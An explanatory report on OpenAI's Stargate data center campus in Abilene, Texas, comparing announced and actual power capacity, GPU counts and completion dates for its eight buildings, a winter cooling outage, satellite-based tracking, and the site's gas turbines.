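# Stargate's data center campus in Abilene, Texas: what was promised and what was built

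## The campus, its builders and the dates they announced

The Stargate campus in Abilene, a small city in West Texas, consists of eight data center buildings where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains and runs AI models. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building program that OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank launched at the White House in January 2025. Builders broke ground in June 2024, seven months before the launch, and the first capacities and dates were announced in July 2024.

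Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land and arranged the connection to the electric grid. Crusoe, which started out running bitcoin miners on waste gas from oil fields, holds the site under a ground lease and designs, builds and operates the buildings. Money comes through a joint venture between Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. The venture began at $3.4 billion for two buildings and grew to $15 billion for all eight. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first two buildings, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025).

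Oracle rents the buildings, buys the chips for them and runs the resulting supercomputer for OpenAI. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Oracle was originally going to sublease the site to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, and that the contract had apparently passed to Stargate. When Crusoe started six more buildings in March 2025, it would not tell the publication whether they were for Stargate.

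### The announcements in order

- July 18, 2024: Crusoe (2024) announced a 200-megawatt data center that it expected to energize in 2025, the first phase of a development that would spread across 1.2 gigawatts of power capacity. Each building would run up to 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI.
- October 15, 2024: Crusoe (2024) and its financiers described the first phase as two buildings with 206 megawatts. They expected the tenant, an unnamed "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company, to start moving in during the first half of 2025, and Crusoe was to deliver the full capacity within the year. The 100,000 GPUs now belonged to the data center as a whole.
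- January 21, 2025: Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told the White House press conference that "there are 10 buildings currently being built, but that will expand to 20", in the transcript by The Singju Post. Ellison put each at half a million square feet and attached no completion date.
- March 18, 2025: Crusoe (2025) announced that work had begun on six more buildings, for a total of eight buildings, about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts. It expected to energize phase one in the first half of 2025 and to complete phase two in mid-2026. Each building would operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s".
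- May 21, 2025: Crusoe (2025) repeated these dates when it announced the $15 billion financing, with one word changed. It now expected to energize phase two in mid-2026, where in March it had expected to complete it.

In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that the site would house 64,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by the end of 2026, with the first 16,000 in place by summer 2025. These figures circulated widely, but no company announced them. Bloomberg's text, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI, Oracle Eye Nvidia Chips for Stargate* (2025), attributes both to one anonymous person. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* repeated them along with OpenAI's comment to Bloomberg, which neither confirmed nor denied the figures but said that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer.

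Ellison's figure of ten buildings is the hardest to reconcile with the other evidence. According to Crusoe, two buildings were under construction in January 2025, and work on the next six began in March. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated record of the site by a research group that tracks AI data centers, implies that crews were also clearing land for the third and fourth buildings around that January. But the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) shows that the ninth building was not registered with the state until December 17, 2025, with a planned start in February 2026. The department registered the tenth on the same day. Ellison was probably including buildings that were only planned. It is even less clear what the "20" referred to, because Defense One (2025) quoted it as "That will expand to 20, and other locations",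 which leaves open whether all twenty were meant for Abilene.

### Why 824 megawatts and 1.2 gigawatts can both be right

Crusoe's power figures look inconsistent. It put the first two buildings at 206 megawatts and all eight at 1,200, so the six later buildings would seem to need about 166 megawatts each, compared with 103 for each of the first two. Yet Crusoe gave all eight the same chip capacity.

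In September 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that six of the eight buildings represented 618 megawatts, or 75% of the total, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That works out to 103 megawatts per building and 824 megawatts for the campus. The later buildings therefore match the first two in capacity, and the 1.2-gigawatt figure must measure something else.

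The 103 megawatts are IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The 1.2 gigawatts are best read as facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical gear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reads them this way and warns that companies have been inconsistent about which measure they report for Stargate sites. Mixing the two makes phase one, at "200+ megawatts" of a 1.2-gigawatt campus, look like a sixth of the project when it is a quarter.

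Dividing 1,200 megawatts of facility power by 824 megawatts of IT power gives a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.46, which is on the high side. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* lists a design target of 1.2 to 1.3 on average, and *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* (Chan, 2026) lists an annualized target of 1.2 to 1.4 for the first phase. At those values, a fully loaded campus would draw about 990 to 1,150 megawatts.

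The gap probably arises because Crusoe's targets are yearly averages, while a site's power capacity has to cover the hottest summer afternoons, when cooling uses the most power. Abilene also cools with air rather than by evaporating water, which saves water but uses more electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares six estimates of facility power at Abilene, which range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and adopts 147. For eight buildings, that comes to 1,176 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts. This explanation is an inference, since Crusoe specifies only "power capacity" in its announcements.

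### How many GPUs fit in a building

The figure of "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building cannot be literally correct. An NVL72 is a whole rack, a cabinet of servers about two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fifty thousand racks would contain 3.6 million GPUs and need at least 5 gigawatts, more than four times the power capacity of the entire campus.

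There is a second possible reading. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module that joins two GPUs to a processor, so 50,000 GB200s could mean 100,000 GPUs. This fails too, less spectacularly. At over 100 kilowatts per 72 GPUs, 100,000 of them need at least 139 megawatts, and the building has 103. (The same sum counts against the 100,000 GPUs per building of July 2024, if Crusoe had chips of this kind in mind.)

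Fifty thousand single GPUs could run on 103 megawatts. They fill about 700 racks, which allows nearly 150 kilowatts for each rack and its share of the networking and other equipment. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single GPUs when they use such phrases.

Oracle's delivery figures are consistent with this. Converge Digest's *Oracle Delivers Big AI Numbers but with Escalating Capex and Guidance Pressure* reports that the site had received more than 96,000 GPUs by December 2025, which is about right for two buildings. In September 2026 Magouyrk reported another 131,000 in the latest quarter, 1.9 times the previous quarter's number, which was therefore about 69,000. The three figures add up to roughly 296,000, or 49,000 for each of the six buildings delivered by then. This is only a rough check, because the sum leaves out any GPUs that arrived between December and February.

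The chip counts in press reports need the same conversion. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025), relaying the Financial Times, described each chip as a pair of GPUs. That would make 800,000 GPUs, too many for 824 megawatts, whereas 400,000 single GPUs would exactly fill eight buildings of 50,000 each. Bloomberg's figure of 64,000 still doesn't match, since it would fill little more than one building, or two and a half if the source meant pairs. Perhaps the source knew only of the early orders. The source was also describing chips, which can arrive on a different schedule from the buildings Crusoe was promising.

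### What counts as finished

An energized building has live electric power, but it may have no working computers for months afterwards. An operational building runs computing work for the customer, though some sources use the word once a few halls are running and others only once the whole building is. Oracle uses "delivered" for capacity it has handed over to its customer. Epoch AI assumes this means the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips but not the building. Crusoe also uses the word, but for buildings it hands over to Oracle.

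Building 1 could be called finished in May, July or September 2025, depending on the milestone used. Its outer shell was due in May and its fit-out in September, according to Lockwood's notes on the project, which draw on Business Insider. The fit-out, or "tenant improvement", is the work of putting offices and data halls into a bare shell, and the filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gives September 15 as its completion date. Computing began before then. Oracle started delivering racks in June, and in July OpenAI described parts of the site as up and running, with early training work under way, as Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape as Oracle and OpenAI expand massive Stargate* reported. Crusoe reached an earlier milestone in April, when it turned over the core areas of the first data hall to its tenant.

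The small change in Crusoe's wording between March and May 2025 matters because energizing six buildings by mid-2026 is an easier promise to keep than completing them.

### How outsiders follow the work

Most of the independent evidence about Abilene comes from overhead images. Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which are frequent but coarse, to work out when land was cleared and roofs were closed. For finer detail it buys commercial images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. These show the chillers, the outdoor machines that carry heat away from the computers, as rows of rectangles with 24 fans each.

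Epoch AI bases its power estimate on the number of chillers on the site and the number of fans on each. It used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a chiller with a given number of fans can remove. It multiplies that capacity by the number of chillers, then divides by an overhead factor because chillers also remove heat from power supplies and lights. The result is IT power, which it multiplies by the peak PUE to get facility power.

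Epoch AI's estimates of IT power from cooling equipment are fairly rough. It expects 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is about 74 to 144 megawatts for a 103-megawatt building. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. At Abilene, the 103-megawatt figure comes from the companies, and the chillers serve as a check on it. The chillers are more useful for checking dates, because a building without them cannot be running 50,000 GPUs.

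Permits fill some of the gaps, but their completion dates can be projections. Epoch AI dates the full operation of Building 2 to December 24, 2025, the completion date in the building's fit-out filing. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registered that filing on December 16, 2024, so the date was projected more than a year in advance. In the images, the building looked unfinished on September 26, 2025 and as finished as its neighbor by January 15, 2026.

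In March 2026 Epoch AI noted fewer parked cars beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, and took this as a hint that the newer pair was still starting up. This is weak evidence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that vehicles show little beyond the likely presence of staff.

According to the same study, ordinary satellite pictures cannot show anything under the roof, including GPUs, racks, and whether any of it is switched on. That makes pictures better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. In the study's main example, the developer of a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but pictures from the same month showed unfinished foundations. Ordinary pictures could not have proved that a finished-looking hall was full of working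 machines. Thermal images can help, since running computers give off heat, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drones to take them.

Epoch AI's first estimates of when buildings at Abilene began operating have tended to be too early. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described two buildings in the caption of a September 2025 image as "likely fully operational". Epoch AI's current record lists only Building 1 as operating at that time, with trucks and construction equipment still around Building 2. On April 17, 2026, the group estimated that four buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, which is the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimate for the other two to late May.

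## The first two buildings

Crews began clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 around May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI. When a reporter from The Information visited in February 2025, two H-shaped buildings stood partly finished on the site. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said people had worked 1.2 million hours there since June, with shifts running day and night. He expected to have the power fully on by June 2025, in about a third of the time many such projects take. Crusoe's other founder, Cully Cavness, had considered whether that speed might earn them a Guinness World Record.

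Crusoe says it met that target. But live power was only the first of several milestones, and filling both buildings with working computers took at least another six months.

### The building schedule

The work went quickly partly because Crusoe started on the interiors before the shells were due to be finished. The table shows the dates on file with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, except those for Building 2's shell, which come from Business Insider by way of Lockwood's notes.

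| Work | Start | Completion date | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1, shell | June 1, 2024 | May 30, 2025 | $292 million |
| Building 1, fit-out | December 12, 2024 | September 15, 2025 | $140 million |
| Building 2, shell | September 2024 | September 2025 | $292 million |
| Building 2, fit-out | March 24, 2025 | December 24, 2025 | $384 million |

In both buildings, the fit-out was to begin about six months before the shell's completion date. But Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by a research firm that tracks data centers and their power plants, dates the first shell's completion to December 2024, the month its fit-out was to start. The filing for that shell also covers a guard house, a fire pump building and various electrical enclosures, and the remaining months may have been for those structures.

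The two buildings are the same size, but the second fit-out costs almost three times as much as the first. The records of the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation list the work in Building 1 as "an office and data hall" and the work in Building 2 as an office and four data halls. The first filing may cover only one hall. If so, September 15 was never the due date for the whole of Building 1, and the filing is weaker evidence for a September finish than it seems. But the filing also gives the floor area of the entire building, so its scope is unclear.

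The four items total $1.1 billion, about a third of the $3.4 billion that Crusoe's joint venture had raised for the two buildings. Lockwood infers that the other $2.3 billion pays for the buildings' contents, which can't include the GPUs because Oracle buys those itself. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the two buildings at $7.8 billion, and the chips presumably account for most of the difference between that figure and the $3.4 billion.

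The filings do not show when the work ended. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation uses them to enforce accessibility rules, and it lists the first shell as "Inspection Complete" without giving a date. Both fit-outs are still listed as "Review Complete", which refers to a check of the plans, although OpenAI has long been using the buildings.

### Live power and the first racks

On September 30, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that phase one was running and that it had energized the first two buildings within a year of starting construction.

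OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 2025) provides good supporting evidence for Building 1. It describes early training work, which would have required live power in at least part of the site.

Crusoe is the only source for the claim about Building 2. The building's shell was not due until September 2025, though this alone doesn't refute the claim. The grid connection was not an obstacle, since the older of the site's two substations dates from 2022 and Epoch AI considers it large enough for both buildings.

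Cleanview gives a later date, September 2025, for energizing the first 200 megawatts. Its timeline has no separate entry for the power coming on, only one for the September announcement that the phase was operational, so Cleanview seems to have treated the two as the same event. September is too late for Building 1, where computers were already running in July, but it could be right for Building 2.

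The June date for the first racks is firmer. OpenAI gave it in its July statement, within weeks of their arrival, and both OpenAI and Crusoe repeated it in September. The other evidence rules out an arrival in early 2025. Both buildings were unfinished in February, and Crusoe did not hand over the core areas of the first data hall until April. In May, a feature in EnergyNow (2025) still said that Oracle "will lease the data center and fill it with servers."

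### How long it took

Crusoe claimed only that two buildings had power within a year, but some press coverage reported that they were live by then. Tomás wrote in the summary of *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* that they "went live within a year of groundbreaking", and further down that they were live "just over a year later".

Counting from June 1, 2024, the first racks arrived after 12 or 13 months, and OpenAI began computing after about 13. Crusoe announced after 16 months that the phase was live, but it described the work on the machines as "early" and did not say that both buildings were full. Epoch AI takes the announcement to mean that Building 1 was fully operational by about September 26, and dates Building 2 to December 24, almost 19 months after the start.

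Oracle's chip deliveries are a check on these dates. Converge Digest reported in December 2025 that Oracle had supplied 96,000 GB200 GPUs, about 96% of the 100,000 that would fill phase one. Oracle had supplied them within about half a year of the first rack.

The same figure helps estimate when Building 1 was full. Epoch AI had no direct evidence that the building was full in late September. It assumed that three months were enough to install 50,000 GPUs, partly because the building looked finished from above. If Oracle's deliveries ran at an even pace from June to December, about 16,000 GPUs arrived each month, and 48,000 to 64,000 had arrived by the end of September, which is just about enough to fill the building. But deliveries of a new product tend to start slowly, and crews still had to install and test the racks, so the building is perhaps as likely to have filled up in October as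 in September.

It is less clear whether all 96,000 were working in December. Converge Digest's summary uses the word "received", which could mean that some racks were still waiting to be installed. An investor report by Zacks uses "delivered", which in Oracle's usage can mean handed over to the customer. The time between receipt and handover may have been short. Oracle told investors that it buys equipment late in construction so that it can start earning from it quickly, and that large AI customers usually start using new capacity within two or three days.

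On March 9, 2026, Oracle posted that "two buildings are completely operational", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). This was the first company statement that clearly covered all of both buildings. Phase one therefore reached full use between December 2025 and early March 2026, 18 to 21 months after work began. Epoch AI's date is near the early end of that range. Satellite images from January, in which Building 2 already looked finished, make the early end more likely.

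Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls Abilene's 12-month timeline the fastest the firm has measured. Cleanview counts from September 2024, when the structures began to rise, to the announcement a year later. Counting from June 2024 until both buildings were full would add at least half a year. The same article also describes a data center that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon began at around the same time as Crusoe and had finished 500 megawatts by June 2025, when Abilene was receiving its first racks. Abilene may hold the record for a single building, but it seems very unlikely to hold the record for capacity.

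### The winter outage

In early 2026, cold weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment at Abilene and stopped computing for days. The newsletter PowerStack dates this to January, only weeks after Building 2 filled up, if Epoch AI's date for that is right.

GB200 racks need liquid cooling because they give off far more heat than fans can remove. Liquid flows past the chips and carries the heat out to the chillers. If the flow stops, the computers have to shut down almost at once. The press accounts don't identify the part that failed, but the outdoor pipes and chillers are the most exposed to frost.

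The outage became widely known in March 2026 through coverage of OpenAI and Oracle's decision to drop a planned expansion. The main report was Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*, winter weather disrupted parts of the liquid cooling and forced "several buildings offline for multiple days". Such reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

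The Information's account, relayed by Cleanview, is somewhat worse for Crusoe. The site reportedly went offline "for days at a time" during its first winter, which sounds like more than one outage, and had problems with power equipment as well as cooling. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" strategy "has definitely not been cheap".

The accounts also differ on whose relations suffered. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, which draws on Bloomberg too, names OpenAI and Crusoe. Tom's Hardware's version is more plausible, because Oracle rents the buildings from Crusoe and has to keep the computers running. Still, two news organizations reported days of downtime and traced it at least partly to the cooling, so there is little reason to doubt that it happened.

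The companies' replies also give little reason to doubt the report of the outage. Oracle and Crusoe both said they were still working together closely. In a post on March 9, Oracle called recent media reports about Abilene "false and incorrect" and said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep". According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, Oracle posted again the next morning that the reporting reflected "a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI data centers are built and operated" and that the site was on schedule. Oracle does not mention the outage in either post as quoted there. It was defending its construction schedule, and a site can be on schedule and still lose its cooling for a few days. When the Bloomberg reporter Ed Ludlow clarified the story after Oracle's first post, he addressed the lease for the expansion and Oracle's wider agreement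 with OpenAI.

The reports say "several buildings" were forced offline, which normally means at least three, but only two were operating. Oracle confirmed that number in March, and Fortune (2026) still counted only two completed buildings near the end of the month. The phrase appears in Tom's Hardware's summaries, so it may not be Bloomberg's own. It may also include Buildings 3 and 4. In mid-January Building 3 appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Building 4 had about 80% of its chillers. Crews could have been filling and testing the cooling there when the cold came, though a building that has never run a customer's computers can hardly be forced offline.

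The simplest explanation is that the writer used "several" to mean both buildings. The outage would then have been more serious than the word suggests, because it would have stopped every computer OpenAI was using at Abilene, close to 100,000 GPUs.

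## The six later buildings

Crusoe began the six later buildings in March 2025 and promised them for mid-2026. By September 10, 2026, Oracle had handed four of them over to OpenAI. In early December it was still uncertain whether the last two were finished.

### How mid-2026 became the end of 2026

Crusoe originally planned to start Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2025 and finish them in March 2026, according to building permits reported by Cleanview. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a fit-out of Building 8 from June 23, 2025 to June 22, 2026, at an estimated cost of $384 million, the same as for Building 2.

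Crusoe can't have kept to that start date. It topped out Building 8, meaning that it finished the frame, only in November 2025, as McNevin, in *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, reported. In June there was no shell to fit out. The state registered the filing on May 14, 2025, two months after work on phase two began, so both dates were early plans. (The filing describes the work as "an office and data hall", as Building 1's does. At $384 million the phrase presumably covers several halls, so it is weak evidence that Building 1's filing was for only one.)

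The companies kept mid-2026 as the completion date through the autumn of 2025. In a September fact sheet, Oracle (2025) wrote that seven more buildings would be complete by then. It said seven because it counted only one building as running, which supports Epoch AI's view that Building 2 was not yet working that month. McNevin's November article still gave mid-2026 for the full campus.

By January 2026, satellite images made that date look doubtful. On September 26, 2025, Building 3 had some of its chillers and Building 4 had a complete roof, according to Epoch AI. Buildings 5 to 8 had few chillers or none on January 15, 2026, and Building 6 still had none on March 24. Building 3 took at least seven months to get from its first chillers to full operation, so the four buildings with hardly any chillers in January were unlikely to be finished by June. The later buildings presumably also needed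 the site's second, larger substation, which was not quite complete in January.

Oracle nevertheless denied any delay, writing in its March 10 post that "any claim that the planned capacity at this site is delayed is inaccurate", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. The article adds that shareholders had sued Oracle over its disclosures about the buildout, which gave the company a reason to answer firmly.

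Seventeen days later, Crusoe (2026) said it expected to finish phase two by the end of 2026. The new date appeared in the middle of a press release about a separate campus for Microsoft, and Crusoe did not describe it as a change.

This is about half a year later than Crusoe originally promised complete buildings, though by May 2025 it was promising only energized ones. Oracle may also have been using the delivery dates in its own contracts, which could be later than the public ones. But its fact sheet had promised complete buildings in mid-2026, and it's hard to see how the site could be on that schedule in March if the builder was aiming for December.

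### How many buildings were running in spring 2026

On April 17, Epoch AI counted four operating buildings with a total of 0.6 gigawatts of facility power, but it retracted that count five days later. It had seen that Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24 and assumed they had started running around April 1. It also expected the whole campus to be complete in the third quarter of 2026, earlier than the date Crusoe had given three weeks before.

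Oracle wrote on April 22, "In Abilene, 200MW is already operational." Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 gigawatts the same day, and its *Changelog* (2026) shows that it also moved its dates for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. The Epoch AI report, as corrected on April 23, gives the new figure but still describes four buildings as operating in one sentence about Abilene, so people could quote either number from it.

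The later date for Buildings 3 and 4, May 23, is a guess. Epoch AI estimated it by adding a month to the date of Oracle's post, and noted that the two buildings would then have taken about 16 months from land clearing to operation, as Building 1 did.

In June, Crusoe, the builder, and Oracle, the tenant, gave different accounts. Crusoe (2026) stated on June 9 that the first two buildings were operational and six were under construction. On June 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered 42% of Abilene's total capacity, a figure it also published in *From the Q4 earnings call*.

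The claims are easier to compare as IT power, at 103 megawatts per building:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Claim | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Epoch AI | Four buildings operational | 412 MW |
| April 22 | Oracle, quoted by Epoch AI | 200 MW operational | about 206 MW |
| May 23 | Epoch AI, revised estimate | Four buildings operational | 412 MW |
| June 9 | Crusoe | Two buildings operational, six under construction | 206 MW |
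| June 10 | Oracle | 42% of capacity delivered | 346 MW |

Oracle's 346 megawatts equal about 3.4 buildings, so Oracle was counting capacity in smaller units, perhaps hall by hall, while Crusoe was counting whole buildings. Both companies could be right if Buildings 3 and 4 were each about two-thirds full and crews were still working on the rest. OpenAI had already used Building 1 before it was finished, training models there in July 2025, two months before the fit-out's completion date.

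Crews may also have filled Building 3 first and then started on Building 4. In that case Crusoe should have counted three operational buildings. But its release was about the company's total contracted capacity and mentioned Abilene only as background, so Crusoe may have reused an old description.

Oracle is the best source on how much equipment was in place, because it owns the chips. Crusoe knows the state of the buildings, and Epoch AI could see only their outsides. If Oracle's figure is right, two outside accounts need correcting. Cleanview wrote in June that Buildings 3 and 4 "still aren't online", citing a recent Crusoe press release, but Oracle had already delivered about 140 megawatts beyond the first two buildings. Epoch AI's date of May 23 was too early for both buildings to be full, because Oracle was still 66 megawatts short of the capacity of four buildings on June 10. At the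 average pace of the following three months, it would have delivered the rest around the start of July, more than three months after the date in the permits.

The April figure of 200 megawatts may have been a little low. Oracle delivered about 69,000 GPUs at Abilene between March and May. At an even pace, about 39,000 of them, enough to use about 80 megawatts, would have arrived by the time of the April post. But most may have come in May, or Oracle may have left out machines it had delivered that OpenAI was not yet running. Either way, the true figure in April was well below the capacity of Epoch AI's four buildings.

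Cleanview argues that the delays allowed Anthropic to get a gigawatt-scale data center before OpenAI did. According to its satellite analysis, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, "five times more capacity than Stargate had at that time". Anthropic did get there first, but the ratio may be too high. It evidently compares 1 gigawatt in Indiana with 200 megawatts of IT power in Abilene. If the Indiana figure covers the whole facility, the comparable figure for Abilene is 0.3 gigawatts, and the ratio is a bit over three.

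### The deliveries of summer 2026

On June 10, Oracle also told investors that it would deliver another 35% of the capacity within 90 days and the rest the following quarter, according to the transcript in Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*. The transcript is machine-made and gets several names wrong, but Converge Digest reported the same schedule.

The first part went almost exactly to plan. Oracle's target implied 77% by September 8, and the six buildings that Magouyrk reported on September 10 made up 75%, a shortfall of about 16 megawatts.

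The June percentage also helps fill a gap in Oracle's GPU count. The count includes the 96,000 supplied by December 2025, about 69,000 in the spring of 2026 and 131,000 in the summer, but omits any supplied from December to February.

We can calculate the missing number from the 42%. A full campus holds about 400,000 GPUs, so 42% is about 168,000. Subtracting the 96,000 and the 69,000 leaves only about 3,000 for the winter quarter. Oracle's figures are rounded, so the true number could be from zero to about 7,000. Phase one was still 4,000 GPUs short of full in December, and the next two buildings weren't ready, so Oracle probably finished filling Building 2 that winter and delivered little else.

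The September percentage also fits Oracle's GPU count. Going from 42% to 75% would take about 132,000 GPUs, and Oracle reported 131,000. Because all these numbers come from Oracle, their agreement shows that the company counts consistently, but doesn't prove that every machine was switched on.

(Another figure from September is easy to confuse with these. Oracle also announced that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs since the end of May. That was the total for all its AI customers, and Abilene accounted for a little over 40% of it.)

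The only independent evidence from that summer is a satellite image from July 27. Epoch AI described Buildings 5 to 8 as roofed and structurally complete, with fit-out still underway, and could not confirm that any of them was operational. Only six weeks later, Oracle reported that six buildings were finished. The two accounts are compatible. If the GPUs were installed at an even pace, more than a third of those for Buildings 5 and 6 would have been in place by late July, but a satellite image would not show them inside the buildings.

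Magouyrk also said on September 10 that OpenAI's recently released model GPT-6 Astra "was trained at our site in Abilene", as Constellation Research reported. This is good evidence that OpenAI was using the site for large-scale work, but little evidence that it was using Buildings 5 and 6. OpenAI had to finish training the model before releasing it, and at that point much of the equipment in those two buildings was new or had not yet arrived. Most of the training probably ran in the first two buildings, and some perhaps in the next two.

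### Have Buildings 7 and 8 started up?

Epoch AI's record now lists all eight buildings as operational from November 1, 2026. It gives Abilene's current IT power as 824 megawatts and its capital cost as $31.2 billion. For the last two buildings, however, this is a projection. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image is from July, when crews were still fitting them out.

Epoch AI made the projection by comparing two images. Building 8 looked roughly the same on March 24, 2026 as Building 3 had in late September 2025. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 became operational in April, seven months after the September image. It assumed Building 8 would also take seven months, which led to the early November estimate.

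But Epoch AI had already dropped the April date. The same record gives May 23 as Building 3's start date, which by this method puts Building 8 at about November 18. If Building 3 was not operational until after June 9, as Crusoe's count implies, the earliest date for Building 8 would be December 5. If Oracle filled Buildings 3 and 4 at the same time until the start of July, the method puts Building 8 at the end of December.

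These later dates may be too pessimistic, because Crusoe and Oracle got faster. Epoch AI assumes that the two buildings delivered over the summer were Buildings 5 and 6, though Magouyrk did not give their numbers. If so, Building 6 had no chillers on March 24 and was delivered to OpenAI by September 10, less than six months later. Building 3 already had some chillers in September 2025 and still needed about eight months or more. Applying Building 3's interval to Building 6 would have predicted a delivery date well after the actual one.

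The order of delivery is also a problem for the method, because progress on the outside is evidently a poor guide to which halls Oracle fills next. Building 6 apparently finished before Building 8, even though it had no chillers in March. Building 8 already had some by then, if it really looked as Building 3 had in September.

Oracle's delivery rate gives another estimate. The last two buildings need about 100,000 GPUs, which would take ten weeks at the summer's pace, until mid or late November, or until January 2027 at the spring's slower pace. The summer's pace is the better guide, as long as Crusoe had the halls ready.

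This roughly matches the schedule Oracle gave in June. If "the subsequent quarter" meant Oracle's fiscal quarter, the remaining capacity was due by November 30. If it meant the 90 days after the first 90, the deadline was early December. Oracle's written version of the remarks is vaguer, with the remaining capacity due "in the subsequent quarters". On the September call Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, according to Epoch AI, even though it had just come close to meeting its first target.

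State filings suggest a somewhat later date. For another Stargate site, in nearby Shackelford County, Epoch AI (2026) adds six months to the filed completion date to allow for installing and testing equipment. The same rule would give a date of December 22, 2026, for Building 8, but six months is probably too long for Abilene. Epoch AI added nothing to the filed completion date for Building 2, and Buildings 3 and 4 seem to have filled up three to four months after theirs.

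Based on these estimates, Oracle will probably have delivered the last two buildings by the end of 2026, and may well have done so already. November 1 is at the early end of the plausible range. Building 7 could be finished before Building 8, in which case seven buildings would be running for a while.

As of December 5, 2026, neither Oracle nor Crusoe appears to have announced that the two buildings are finished. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they are unfinished, because Oracle has given most of its Abilene figures when reporting quarterly results. FN2's *Oracle Corporation earnings overview* lists the next report for December 14.

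## Power supply and the abandoned expansion

At full load on a hot day, the eight buildings need about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In March 2025, Crusoe announced a grid connection of that size. Lancium was to add large solar arrays and batteries on the customer's side of the utility meter. The campus would also use power from nearby wind farms. Crusoe planned to use natural gas turbines only for backup power.

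The grid connection and the turbines now exist. The solar arrays and batteries apparently don't.

### What was built

Grid power reaches the campus through two substations. The older one dates from 2022, is rated at 200 megawatts and was expanded in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The newer one is rated at 1 gigawatt. It was unfinished in September 2025, nearly complete in January 2026 and looked complete in July. The substations' combined rating matches the promised 1.2 gigawatts.

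The newer substation was probably live by September 2026, although a substation can look finished before it carries power. The six buildings Oracle had delivered by then would draw at least 740 megawatts at full load, even at the most efficient of Crusoe's design targets. The older substation and the gas plant could together supply only about 560 megawatts.

The gas plant has ten turbines with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts. In September 2025, five were in place beside Building 2 and the other five were under construction. Cleanview says the plant was completed in January 2026, 13 months after work began, and Epoch AI judged that it looked complete in an image from March 24.

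There is no public sign of solar panels or batteries on the campus. A December 2024 site drawing in the state's permit files marks a battery unit as "future". A year later Lancium was still exploring both technologies, according to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, who interviewed the company's chief executive. (The drawing also shows "Solar gensets", but these are gas turbines from a manufacturer called Solar Turbines.)

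Robb also mentions a link to a wind farm but doesn't make clear whether the link exists yet. Crusoe says it can "primarily draw from the region's robust and growing supply of renewable energy", but this describes the mix of power on the Texas grid, and any customer on that grid could say the same.

### Is the gas plant backup or regular supply?

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ, 2025) has published Crusoe's permit application, which lists five turbines of 38 megawatts and five of 34.1. Crusoe calls the turbines backup, but the application states that each is "expected to run 8,760 hours" in any 12 months, which is every hour of the year. The diesel generators in the same application have limits of 100 or 300 hours.

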